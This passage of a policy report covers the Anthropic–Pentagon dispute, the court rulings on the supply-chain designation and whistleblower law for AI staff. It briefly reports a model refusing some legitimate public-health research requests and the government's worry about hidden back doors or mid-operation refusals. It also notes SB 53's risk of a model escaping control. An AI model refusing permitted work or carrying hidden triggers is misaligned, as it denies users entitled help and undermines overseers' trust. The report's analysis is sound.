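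| 3 March | Hegseth excluded Anthropic from certain Pentagon procurement under two statutes | Binding procurement decision | Accept the exclusion or challenge it |

Anthropic therefore never disobeyed a lawful direction in this dispute. If the Pentagon had used the Defense Production Act, the company would have faced a real order, and refusing would have meant disobeying it.

### What staff at other companies did

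While OpenAI was still negotiating its own Pentagon contract, Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that they urged the leaders of both companies to stand together and keep refusing the demands that Anthropic had refused. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* reports an early count of nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google. By 10 March the total was nearly 900, according to Nolan. More than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits on Gemini.

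All of this was voice in Hirschman's sense, and it required fairly little sacrifice. The signatories were asking their leaders to refuse, which is a much smaller step than refusing an assignment themselves. There were also few of them, nearly 900, compared with Alphabet's workforce of more than 180,000, though many of those employees have nothing to do with AI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told his staff that the company's contract would include the same safety guidelines that Anthropic wanted. OpenAI reached its agreement within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Nolan describes OpenAI as "seemingly agreeing to terms Anthropic had rejected". In a memo to his own employees, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater", referring to a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had announced. Both descriptions could be partly right if OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's clause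 and relied on technical safeguards. An OpenAI engineer could not have learned from either chief executive whether the company had kept the two limits, and would have had to read the contract.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI since November 2024, resigned. She said surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She objected partly to how the decision was made, and she might have stayed if OpenAI had taken longer and explained more.

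Other employees went to court. On 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits, and within hours more than 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting it. They signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists further briefs from employees of the two companies on 13 March and 22 April. The signatories dissented openly, since they gave their arguments to a court, where the government could answer them.

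Internal candour suffered a little, however. Someone leaked Amodei's memo, and government lawyers later cited it as a reason to distrust his company, although it became public only after Hegseth had signed the designation. Executives who expect their staff memos to be cited in court will write blander ones, so employees will know less when they must decide how they feel about a government contract.

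### One label struck down and the other upheld

Hegseth had used two statutes, which sent the dispute to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The statute before her, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. She also found that Hegseth had no power to ban all dealings between contractors and the company. Lin issued a permanent injunction but left the Pentagon free to end its own contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

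The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit took the opposite view on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought this wording required no hostile intent. The judges also concluded that the government had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, and that its public advocacy played no part.

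Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that she read the 2018 act as requiring malicious intent too.

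Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The exclusion under the 2018 act remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*), and the Pentagon can direct its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their Pentagon work.

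The two rulings differ in how they protect employees and their companies. Under Lin's reasoning, a company that refuses a clause and publicly explains why is safe from sweeping penalties for its criticism. Under the appeals court's reasoning, the company's speech is still protected, but its refusal may count as evidence that its product is a risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company that declined to send employees into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk.

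### What the Pentagon feared

In the four-page memorandum on which the designation rested, Michael made two accusations that have little to do with open refusal. He wrote that Anthropic could disable its model or change how it behaved "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model might contain hidden biases or back doors. If either were true, the Pentagon would have been facing possible sabotage.

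The evidence on the first accusation favours Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, or see what the Pentagon asked it. The government dropped the claim. Anthropic also could not enforce its two restrictions and had to rely on the Pentagon to honour them.

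The second accusation is harder to dismiss, because developers can train a model to refuse. Unlike a refusal written into a contract, which everyone who signs can see, a trained refusal may appear only when someone makes a request that triggers it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude declined some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem, and nothing suggested malice, but the appeals court counted the incident against the company. According to Steptoe, the judges found it reasonable to worry that lives might be lost if a model refused during an operation.

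The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they approve it, which should catch most such refusals. Tests cannot cover every request a commander might make, so some risk remains, as it does with any developer's model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no more dangerous in this respect than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. Requiring developers to disclose what they have trained a model to decline would address the danger more directly than excluding the one supplier that had put its limits in writing.

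The courts also interpreted one episode differently. An unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The appeals court treated this as the company asserting that the operation would break its terms. Lin noted that the Pentagon had identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop that use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it took any action against the company, that Anthropic did not object to the use. Doubts that reach a customer second-hand in the middle of a contract are alarming even when no action follows. Staff with such doubts would do better to raise them with a named official.

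### Who should decide what the armed forces may do

Governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for how they use force. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, defended a contract for army headsets on these grounds when employees protested in 2019, saying the company would not withhold technology from institutions elected in democracies. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, supported the Pentagon in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

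Practical considerations support him. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Lin saw this offer as more flexible than a flat ban. But an officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company to answer the phone, and it would be reckless to design a defence that depends on an answer. If engineers prohibit autonomous weapons themselves, voters who want the weapons cannot vote the engineers out, whereas voters who dislike them can already press Congress for a ban.

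Staff who refuse have a good argument that the lawfulness of the work is less reassuring than it seems, because American surveillance law developed when watching someone took effort. The police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a telephone company, yet federal agencies have bought similar records from data brokers without one. A few analysts can study only a fraction of millions of such records, but an AI system could compile a profile of everybody in them. Amodei made essentially this argument to the Pentagon when he wrote that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

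The rules on autonomous weapons are looser still. The main one is the Pentagon's own directive, which requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and the Secretary can rewrite it. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" therefore accepts whatever the customer's lawyers consider lawful, now and in future. Those lawyers often decide in secret, and a court is unlikely to review their decisions. A legal weapon can also be unreliable. The engineers who trained the model may know better than anyone that it cannot yet tell a combatant from a farmer, and a free society does not usually make people build things that they expect to kill the wrong person.

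These positions conflict less than the speeches of February 2026 suggested. Thayer allows a company to decline business, and Anthropic acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Elected officials can make the final decision on how they use a product without having a right to a particular company's help. A supplier should state its limits before signing and then keep to its contract, and the government should be free to choose another supplier. This works only if other suppliers exist, and Hegseth said that he had many. If only one company had a capability that the country needed, the case for compelling that company by law to provide it would be much stronger, and so would the case for having Congress set the limits.

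Penalties beyond the loss of business are a mistake even from the government's point of view. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Several had served in Democratic administrations and may not be neutral about Hegseth, but their argument is consistent with the earlier arithmetic. A company that has seen an honest refusal punished may sign the next contract with private reservations, and its engineers may keep their doubts about a system to themselves.

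### Channels for refusal

The simplest channel is a transfer to other work. In October 2018, while competing for the Pentagon's cloud contract, Microsoft said employees who did not want to work on a project could ask to move to another. This suits the AI professionals surveyed in 2020, very few of whom expected to resign over a battlefield project they disliked. It also gives the government a team willing to do the work. But transfers have the drawback Hirschman described, because they remove the people most alert to what might go wrong. A company could reduce this loss by letting those who transfer keep access to the project's safety reviews.

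An employer's promise to let staff refuse government work protects them less than a legal right would. Most American employees work at will, so a company can generally dismiss an engineer who refuses a lawful assignment. Many states make an exception for someone who refuses to commit a crime. Federal law also requires employers to accommodate religious objections unless doing so would be a substantial burden, and it treats some deeply held moral beliefs as religious. Neither rule protects an engineer who refuses only because they think a targeting system is not ready.

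In medicine, some conscience clauses are written into law. Under Britain's Abortion Act of 1967, nobody has to take part in an abortion to which they conscientiously object, except to save the patient's life or prevent grave permanent injury. Objectors must prove their objection if challenged. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the clause covers only direct participation, so it did not protect two senior midwives who objected to supervising and supporting staff involved in abortions. Without such a limit, one objecting manager could delay the work of a whole ward.

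Italy has a similar clause, and roughly two-thirds of its gynaecologists have used it. In some regions, women have had to travel to find a doctor who will perform a legal abortion. A right of refusal that is harmless when a few people use it can defeat a law when most of a profession does, so a government that grants one needs to know how many people are still willing to do the work.

Conscription offers a narrower model. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that a conscientious objector must oppose all wars, not just the one he has been called to fight. Hardly any AI staff would meet that test. Anthropic was willing to support foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and objected to only two uses.

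A conscience clause for AI staff would have to allow selective objection but limit what people can refuse. It could let employees refuse to build or adapt a system for a use they think wrong. It should not let them refuse to shut down a dangerous model, carry out safety tests or answer an official's questions truthfully, because other people's safety depends on these tasks and doing them seldom makes anyone complicit in harm. Employees who could foresee an objection would declare it when they joined a project, so that the company had time to find a substitute. Anyone who objected would also hand over their work properly.

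Contracts can do something similar for whole companies. A contract could list the uses the supplier will not support and any requests its model will decline, and require the supplier to continue for a fixed period if either side ends the arrangement. Trump and Hegseth announced a six-month transition after Amodei had offered to help with one. If the contract had already provided for a transition, neither side would have needed an ultimatum to separate in an orderly way.

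A 2026 proposal for Alphabet would create an advisory body to review government contracts. If the body reviewed contracts before the company signed them, staff could raise objections with it when a refusal would disrupt the government least. Management would still decide, so officials would receive one answer from the company instead of negotiating with several thousand signatories.

Advisory bodies at technology companies have a poor record. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after more than 2,000 employees objected to one of its members. In 2022, the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted eight to four against a limited trial of armed drones. The company announced a plan for Taser drones in schools anyway, and nine of the twelve members resigned. That was open dissent, and Axon paused the project, but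 the board had influence mainly through its members' resignations.

A review body at Alphabet would be more likely to last if the company had to answer its advice in writing and staff had some say over who sat on it. Some members would also need security clearances. The Google researchers who wrote to Pichai in April 2026 were worried about classified work, and reviewers without clearance could not read the contracts that matter most to those researchers.

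## How the law protects staff who report to government

The government soon knows when staff openly refuse a task, but it may never learn that a company skipped a safety test unless someone inside speaks up. Regulators can read the reports AI developers publish, and outside evaluators can test a finished model, but neither can easily see what managers knew before the release. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. An official who had heard those warnings could at least have asked to see the tests.

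The best evidence on who uncovers wrongdoing comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds that management did not reveal, employees brought 17 per cent to light, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators each uncovered 13 per cent, auditors 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, 7 per cent.

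These figures probably understate how much AI developers' staff matter. A suspicious journalist or investor can compare a company's accounts with those of its competitors, but an AI company's internal test records have no public equivalent.

### Illegal or only dangerous?

Suppose a tester at a large developer in San Francisco finds that a new model gives unexpectedly good advice on making a pathogen more infectious. The company's published safety framework requires a second round of tests after such a result. Her manager releases the model without that second round, and she wonders whether to tell the government.

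Under most American whistleblower laws, she would need to believe that the company had broken the law. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes that fairly easy to believe here. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company that trains the largest models and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it, or it can be fined up to $1 million. Skipping the tests is therefore illegal even if the model never hurts anyone.

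If the framework had said nothing about a second round, the release would be dangerous but legal. SB 53 would still protect the tester if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, but only if the danger resulted from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would also have to involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Help with a pathogen could qualify, but a chatbot encouraging a few users to harm themselves would not, however good the evidence.

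Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, prefer the standard in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. The bill would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. They slightly overstate the contrast with SB 53 when they write that it protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. SB 53 also protects employees who report that a developer has broken its own framework, without requiring them to show any danger.

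If the tester is mistaken about the pathogen, SB 53 still protects her as long as her belief was reasonable, since few people would report anything if they could be fired for an honest mistake. Employers can fairly reply that a mistaken report may still do damage, since officials may act on it as quickly as they did on Amazon's disputed warning about Anthropic's models. But officials can reduce this danger by checking a report before they act on it, without weakening the protection of the person who made it.

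### The "Right to Warn" letter

Well before SB 53, AI staff had complained that whistleblower protections focused on illegal conduct and neglected conduct that was dangerous but legal. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign its exit agreement. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

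The signatories thought AI could bring great benefits, but feared that it would entrench inequality, spread misinformation and perhaps escape human control, which could end in human extinction. They argued that AI companies knew far more than outsiders about what their models could do and how well the safeguards worked, but had only weak obligations to share this with governments and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervised them effectively, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Yet confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", they wrote, and ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use because many of the risks were not yet illegal.

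They asked the companies for four commitments:

- Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity that staff had already earned.
- To set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- To let staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided they protected trade secrets.
- Not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

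The fourth commitment was the most contentious, because it would let individual employees judge when the proper channels had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first try an adequate anonymous channel if the company had one. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

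SB 53 adopts part of the second commitment. A large developer must let its risk staff report anonymously inside the company and must give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers must see the reports at least quarterly, except for any report that accuses them. There is some evidence that such channels help. In a 2020 article, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined nearly two million internal reports at American companies and found that companies whose staff used internal reporting systems more had fewer lawsuits and paid about 20 per cent less in settlements over the next three years. Companies that encourage reports may also be better run, which could explain some of the difference.

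The fourth commitment has no counterpart in SB 53, which does not protect a report to a newspaper. Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, a worker may go public if the authorities have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in complicated cases. The worker may do so sooner if there is an imminent danger to the public.

### Who may report, and to whom

SB 53 covers the tester because it protects any employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It probably does not cover a colleague who maintains the servers and notices someone copying the model's weights. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Luskin (2025) also thinks the law falls short, but credits it with protecting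 internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights.

The colleague can still rely on Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. SB 53 leaves that right intact. The section would therefore protect him if he reported the skipped tests, but not if he reported a danger that breaks no law.

SB 53 protects the tester if she reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect her if she reports to outside evaluators or foreign regulators, such as the European Commission's AI Office, even though that office might be the body best able to act on her evidence.

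The AI Office has run its own reporting channel since November 2025. People who work with AI developers can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language. They can stay anonymous and still answer officials' questions through an encrypted inbox. This is an advantage over an anonymous letter, because officials often cannot act on a technical claim until they have asked how its author knows. For the first eight months, however, people who used the channel had confidentiality but little protection from retaliation, because Article 87 of the AI Act, which extends the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act, did not apply until 2 August 2026.

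The Directive protects far more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, former employees, job applicants and colleagues who help someone report. It covers reports of breaches that have happened or are very likely to, and of conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording. The AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks is so broad that ignoring a serious danger is probably a breach, which gives employees more to report.

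Most of the leading developers' staff work outside the EU, however, and member states put the Directive into effect through their own employment laws. An employee in Paris who is dismissed for reporting to the AI Office can ask a French court to undo the dismissal, but an employee in San Francisco who sends the same report would probably have to rely on American law.

New York and Illinois protect AI staff through general laws. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers former employees and many contractors, and it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety with no minimum number of victims. The employee must normally try to warn the employer first, but need not if, for example, she reasonably expects someone to destroy the evidence. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the most advanced models from 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower section. Illinois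 has also protected reports of danger since 1 January 2025, when a 2024 amendment to its Whistleblower Act took effect, although Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among the states, which mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking.

| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | Proof of retaliation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the law's safety and transparency rules | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Employee shows that the report contributed; employer then needs clear and convincing evidence of another reason | Injunction, legal fees, and remedies under other state laws |
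| EU Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff, applicants | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | Company channel, national authorities, AI Office; the public in limited cases | Employer must justify any harm that follows a report | Interim relief and full compensation under national law |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Employees, former employees, many contractors | Lawbreaking; substantial and specific danger to the public | Supervisors and public bodies | Employee proves the link; employer may show other grounds | Job back, lost pay, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
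| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees | Lawbreaking; substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | Supervisors and government agencies | Employee proves the link; employer may show that it acted solely on other grounds | Job back, lost pay, legal fees, damages of up to $10,000 and a $10,000 penalty |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees, contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses | Congress, federal agencies, managers | As in California | Job back, double lost pay, legal fees |

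Connecticut has also protected AI developers' staff since 1 October 2026. Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation* finds that the state's rules largely mirror California's, including their focus on employees who assess and manage catastrophic risks.

### What confidentiality terms can forbid

The tester has almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 forbids developers to make or enforce a contract that prevents a protected report, and the EU Directive stops employers from making staff waive their rights. Trade-secret law gives less protection. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

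She can therefore attach the results if she is reporting the skipped tests, but that immunity does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law or reports to a European official. In those cases, she would be safer describing what the model can do and leaving out how the company built it, but officials would then find her claim harder to check.

Companies are right to worry about where such reports end up, because a report about a dangerous model may contain methods that a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would pay for. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and the Attorney General must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and national security before sharing one with another part of government. The law has much less detail on how securely the Attorney General must store the reports.

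SB 53 gives less protection to staff who report on military work. The act does not count lawful federal government activity as a catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. Leaks about military work could do the most damage, so it is reasonable to limit reports to a few officials. Separate federal laws let employees of defence and intelligence contractors take some concerns to an inspector general, an independent official who investigates a department from inside government. If a company's policy covers only what staff must keep secret and leaves out the inspector general, staff are left to choose between silence and an illegal leak.

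Reporting can also protect national security. Grassley's bill would protect staff who tell the government about security lapses like the ones OpenAI employees raised only inside the company.

### Proving retaliation

If the tester writes to the Attorney General and the company dismisses her a month later for missing deadlines, SB 53 requires her to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor, though not necessarily the main one. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If a judge thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the missed deadlines alone would have led to her dismissal, the company would win under the usual civil standard but lose under this one.

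The burden of proof matters because employers and employees nearly always disagree about the reason for a dismissal. OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

Safety staff may also be harder to protect, because finding problems is their job and an employer can describe a warning as routine work. Some American courts have required federal employees in that position to prove "actual retaliation", which is harder than proving that the warning was a contributing factor in how they were treated. A bill by Grassley and Senator Ron Wyden would reverse those decisions, according to a summary on Capitol Releases. SB 53 avoids this problem for AI developers' staff, since the people it covers are those whose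 work is to assess or manage risk.

Even when the standard of proof favours the employee, a lawsuit can last so long that an AI researcher would return to a much-changed field. Trevor Murray, a strategist at the bank UBS, lost his job in 2012 after complaining that colleagues had pressed him to skew his research. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that he did not have to prove that the bank intended to retaliate. In 2025, thirteen years after he lost his job, an appeal court overturned his award because of an error in the jury instructions.

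SB 53 therefore lets a court order temporary relief while a case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other staff into silence, and the company cannot suspend the order by appealing. This may be the most useful part of the law for a government that wants information, because colleagues will watch what happens to the tester in the first few weeks.

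### Lessons from nuclear power

SB 53's million-dollar penalties apply to breaches of its safety and transparency rules, not to retaliation, so a dismissed employee mostly has to pursue the case herself. Nuclear workers get more help from the government. They can complain to the Department of Labor, which can order a company to reinstate them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can separately fine a plant's operator for retaliating. Federal law mainly protects nuclear workers who report violations, but nuclear rules are so detailed that almost any serious hazard involves a violation.

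These protections did little to spare George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, from trouble. In 1992 he found that the Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut was moving all of a reactor's hot fuel at once into a storage pool, though the company had not shown that the pool could safely take it. He pressed his managers for well over a year before he went to the commission, whose staff had known about the practice and let it continue. Time magazine put his story on its cover in March 1996.

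The commission then became much stricter. It kept Millstone's three reactors shut (one never reopened) and made the company bring in an independent team to check how it treated employees who raised concerns. In 1997 the commission fined the company $2.1 million.

The case suggests that legal protection for AI staff does little good when the official who receives a report lacks the will or expertise to follow it up. But a regulator that controls whether a plant may operate can make a company change how it treats its staff, which an individual lawsuit is unlikely to do.

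### Paying people to report

Laws against retaliation at best leave whistleblowers no better off than before they reported. Among the frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied, 82 per cent of the employees who blew the whistle under their own names said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. The three economists were surprised that anyone came forward without a reward.

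Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Health care companies sell a great deal to the government, so fraud there often qualifies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the health care frauds in the sample, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Other differences between the industries may explain part of the gap, but it is large. The economists found no sign that the rewards had attracted more frivolous lawsuits. Senator Chuck Grassley's office, in *Grassley Celebrates National Whistleblower Appreciation Day* (2026), says that the government has recovered about $85 billion under the act since he strengthened it in 1986, although some of that money came from cases the government started itself.

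The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in cases worth over $1 million, and it has awarded them more than $2 billion since 2011. Such a programme needs a large staff to sort good tips from bad ones. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received nearly 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

AI staff can already use these programmes if their employer defrauds investors or a government customer. A reward for safety reports would be harder to design. At the SEC's top rate of 30 per cent, SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation would yield an award of $300,000, whereas Sayidali and colleagues put the equity that Kokotajlo risked at nearly $2 million. The fine would have to be about $6.7 million for the award to match that. A share of the fine would also pay nothing to someone whose early warning prevented the violation, even though a safety regulator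 wants that kind of report most. A fixed payment for useful information might work better, but officials would have to decide how much to pay for a warning about an accident that never happened.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which has Democratic co-sponsors. His office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* argues that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from telling the federal government what they know. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* explains that, under the bill, staff could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and anyone who suffered retaliation could win their job back with double the lost pay.

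In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Any single senator can block a bill under that procedure. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and Grassley's bill was still pending in early November.

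If this Congress does not pass the bill before the next one meets in January 2027, the bill will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats, who won both chambers in the midterm elections, seem eager to investigate technology companies. That may help a whistleblower bill, although the party has not yet settled how it will handle AI.

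Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's proposal the strongest so far. They praise it for requiring only a reasonable belief and for barring contracts that force disputes into private arbitration. But they think it doesn't address some of the pressures on AI staff, and they want Congress to borrow more from existing whistleblower laws.

The SEC can penalise an agreement that discourages people from reporting to it, even if the company has never enforced the agreement, and this power is worth borrowing. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million over agreements that barred staff from disclosing confidential information, with no exception for reports to the SEC. An AI regulator with the same power could have acted against OpenAI's exit agreements without waiting for an employee to put his savings at risk. Congress could also add rewards for reporting, which the bill does not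 offer.

The federal bill might have to work alongside other legislation that changes what counts as a violation. Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to protect whistleblowers, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that it would also override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting. The tester in San Francisco could report the skipped tests because California had made her company's safety framework binding. If Congress replaced that rule, she would need an equally clear federal rule to cite.

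## Inspectors and responsible officers inside the firm

Whistleblower laws help a government only when an employee decides to come forward. Officials can also arrange for someone inside a company to look for problems as part of their job. How much that person tells the government depends a good deal on who pays them, who can dismiss them, what they are allowed to see and who they report to. Older industries have tried four versions of this role.

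| Design | Who pays | Who can dismiss | What they see | To whom they report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident government inspector (US nuclear plants) | The regulator, which recovers its costs through fees on the industry | The regulator | Almost anything a plant employee can see | The regulator |
| Employee acting as the regulator's delegate (US aircraft certification) | The manufacturer | The manufacturer; the regulator can withdraw the delegate's authority | The designs and tests they approve | Managers in the company, and the regulator |
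| Outside auditor (company accounts, factory pollution) | Usually the company | Usually the company | Whatever the law or the contract provides | The company, and often the regulator or the public |
| Officer with a personal legal duty (EU data protection officers, UK senior managers in banking) | The company | The company, with some legal limits for data protection officers | Their own area of the business | Top management, with a duty to deal openly with the regulator |

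### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has posted resident inspectors at power plants since 1978, normally at least two per site. The plant gives them an office, and the commission's rules entitle them to access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming. Inspectors have to move to another site after about seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people there. A mechanic can mention a worry to an inspector in the corridor, which is much easier than writing to the commission.

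Resident inspectors can still miss a serious danger. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. The acid had been collecting for years. The commission's staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but they let it run until mid-February after the company gave them misleading information about its past inspections. The company later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution, and juries convicted an engineer and an engineering manager of concealing information from the commission. The inspectors had the right to look almost anywhere, but they couldn't check everything themselves and relied on what the engineers told them.

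### Officers with duties of their own

EU law requires many organisations that handle personal data on a large scale to appoint a data protection officer. The company pays the officer but may not tell them how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports to the highest level of management and is the regulator's point of contact. If the company breaks the law, the regulator fines the company, so the officer faces fairly little personal risk.

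Since 2016, senior managers at British banks have needed the regulators' approval before starting, though they have no special protection from dismissal. Each has a written statement of what they are responsible for, and the regulators can fine a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Senior managers must also disclose anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know, even if nobody has asked.

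Regulators have applied the British rules to at least one technical manager. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not properly checking that the main supplier was ready. A government could similarly require an AI developer to name the person who confirms that a model's safety tests are complete. That person would have a reason to ask awkward questions before a release, and officials would know whom to contact.

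Personal liability can also make managers less candid once something has gone wrong. Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, had a duty to be open, but he approved a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The regulator banned him from senior roles for breaching that duty.

### How Boeing's employees certified the 737 MAX

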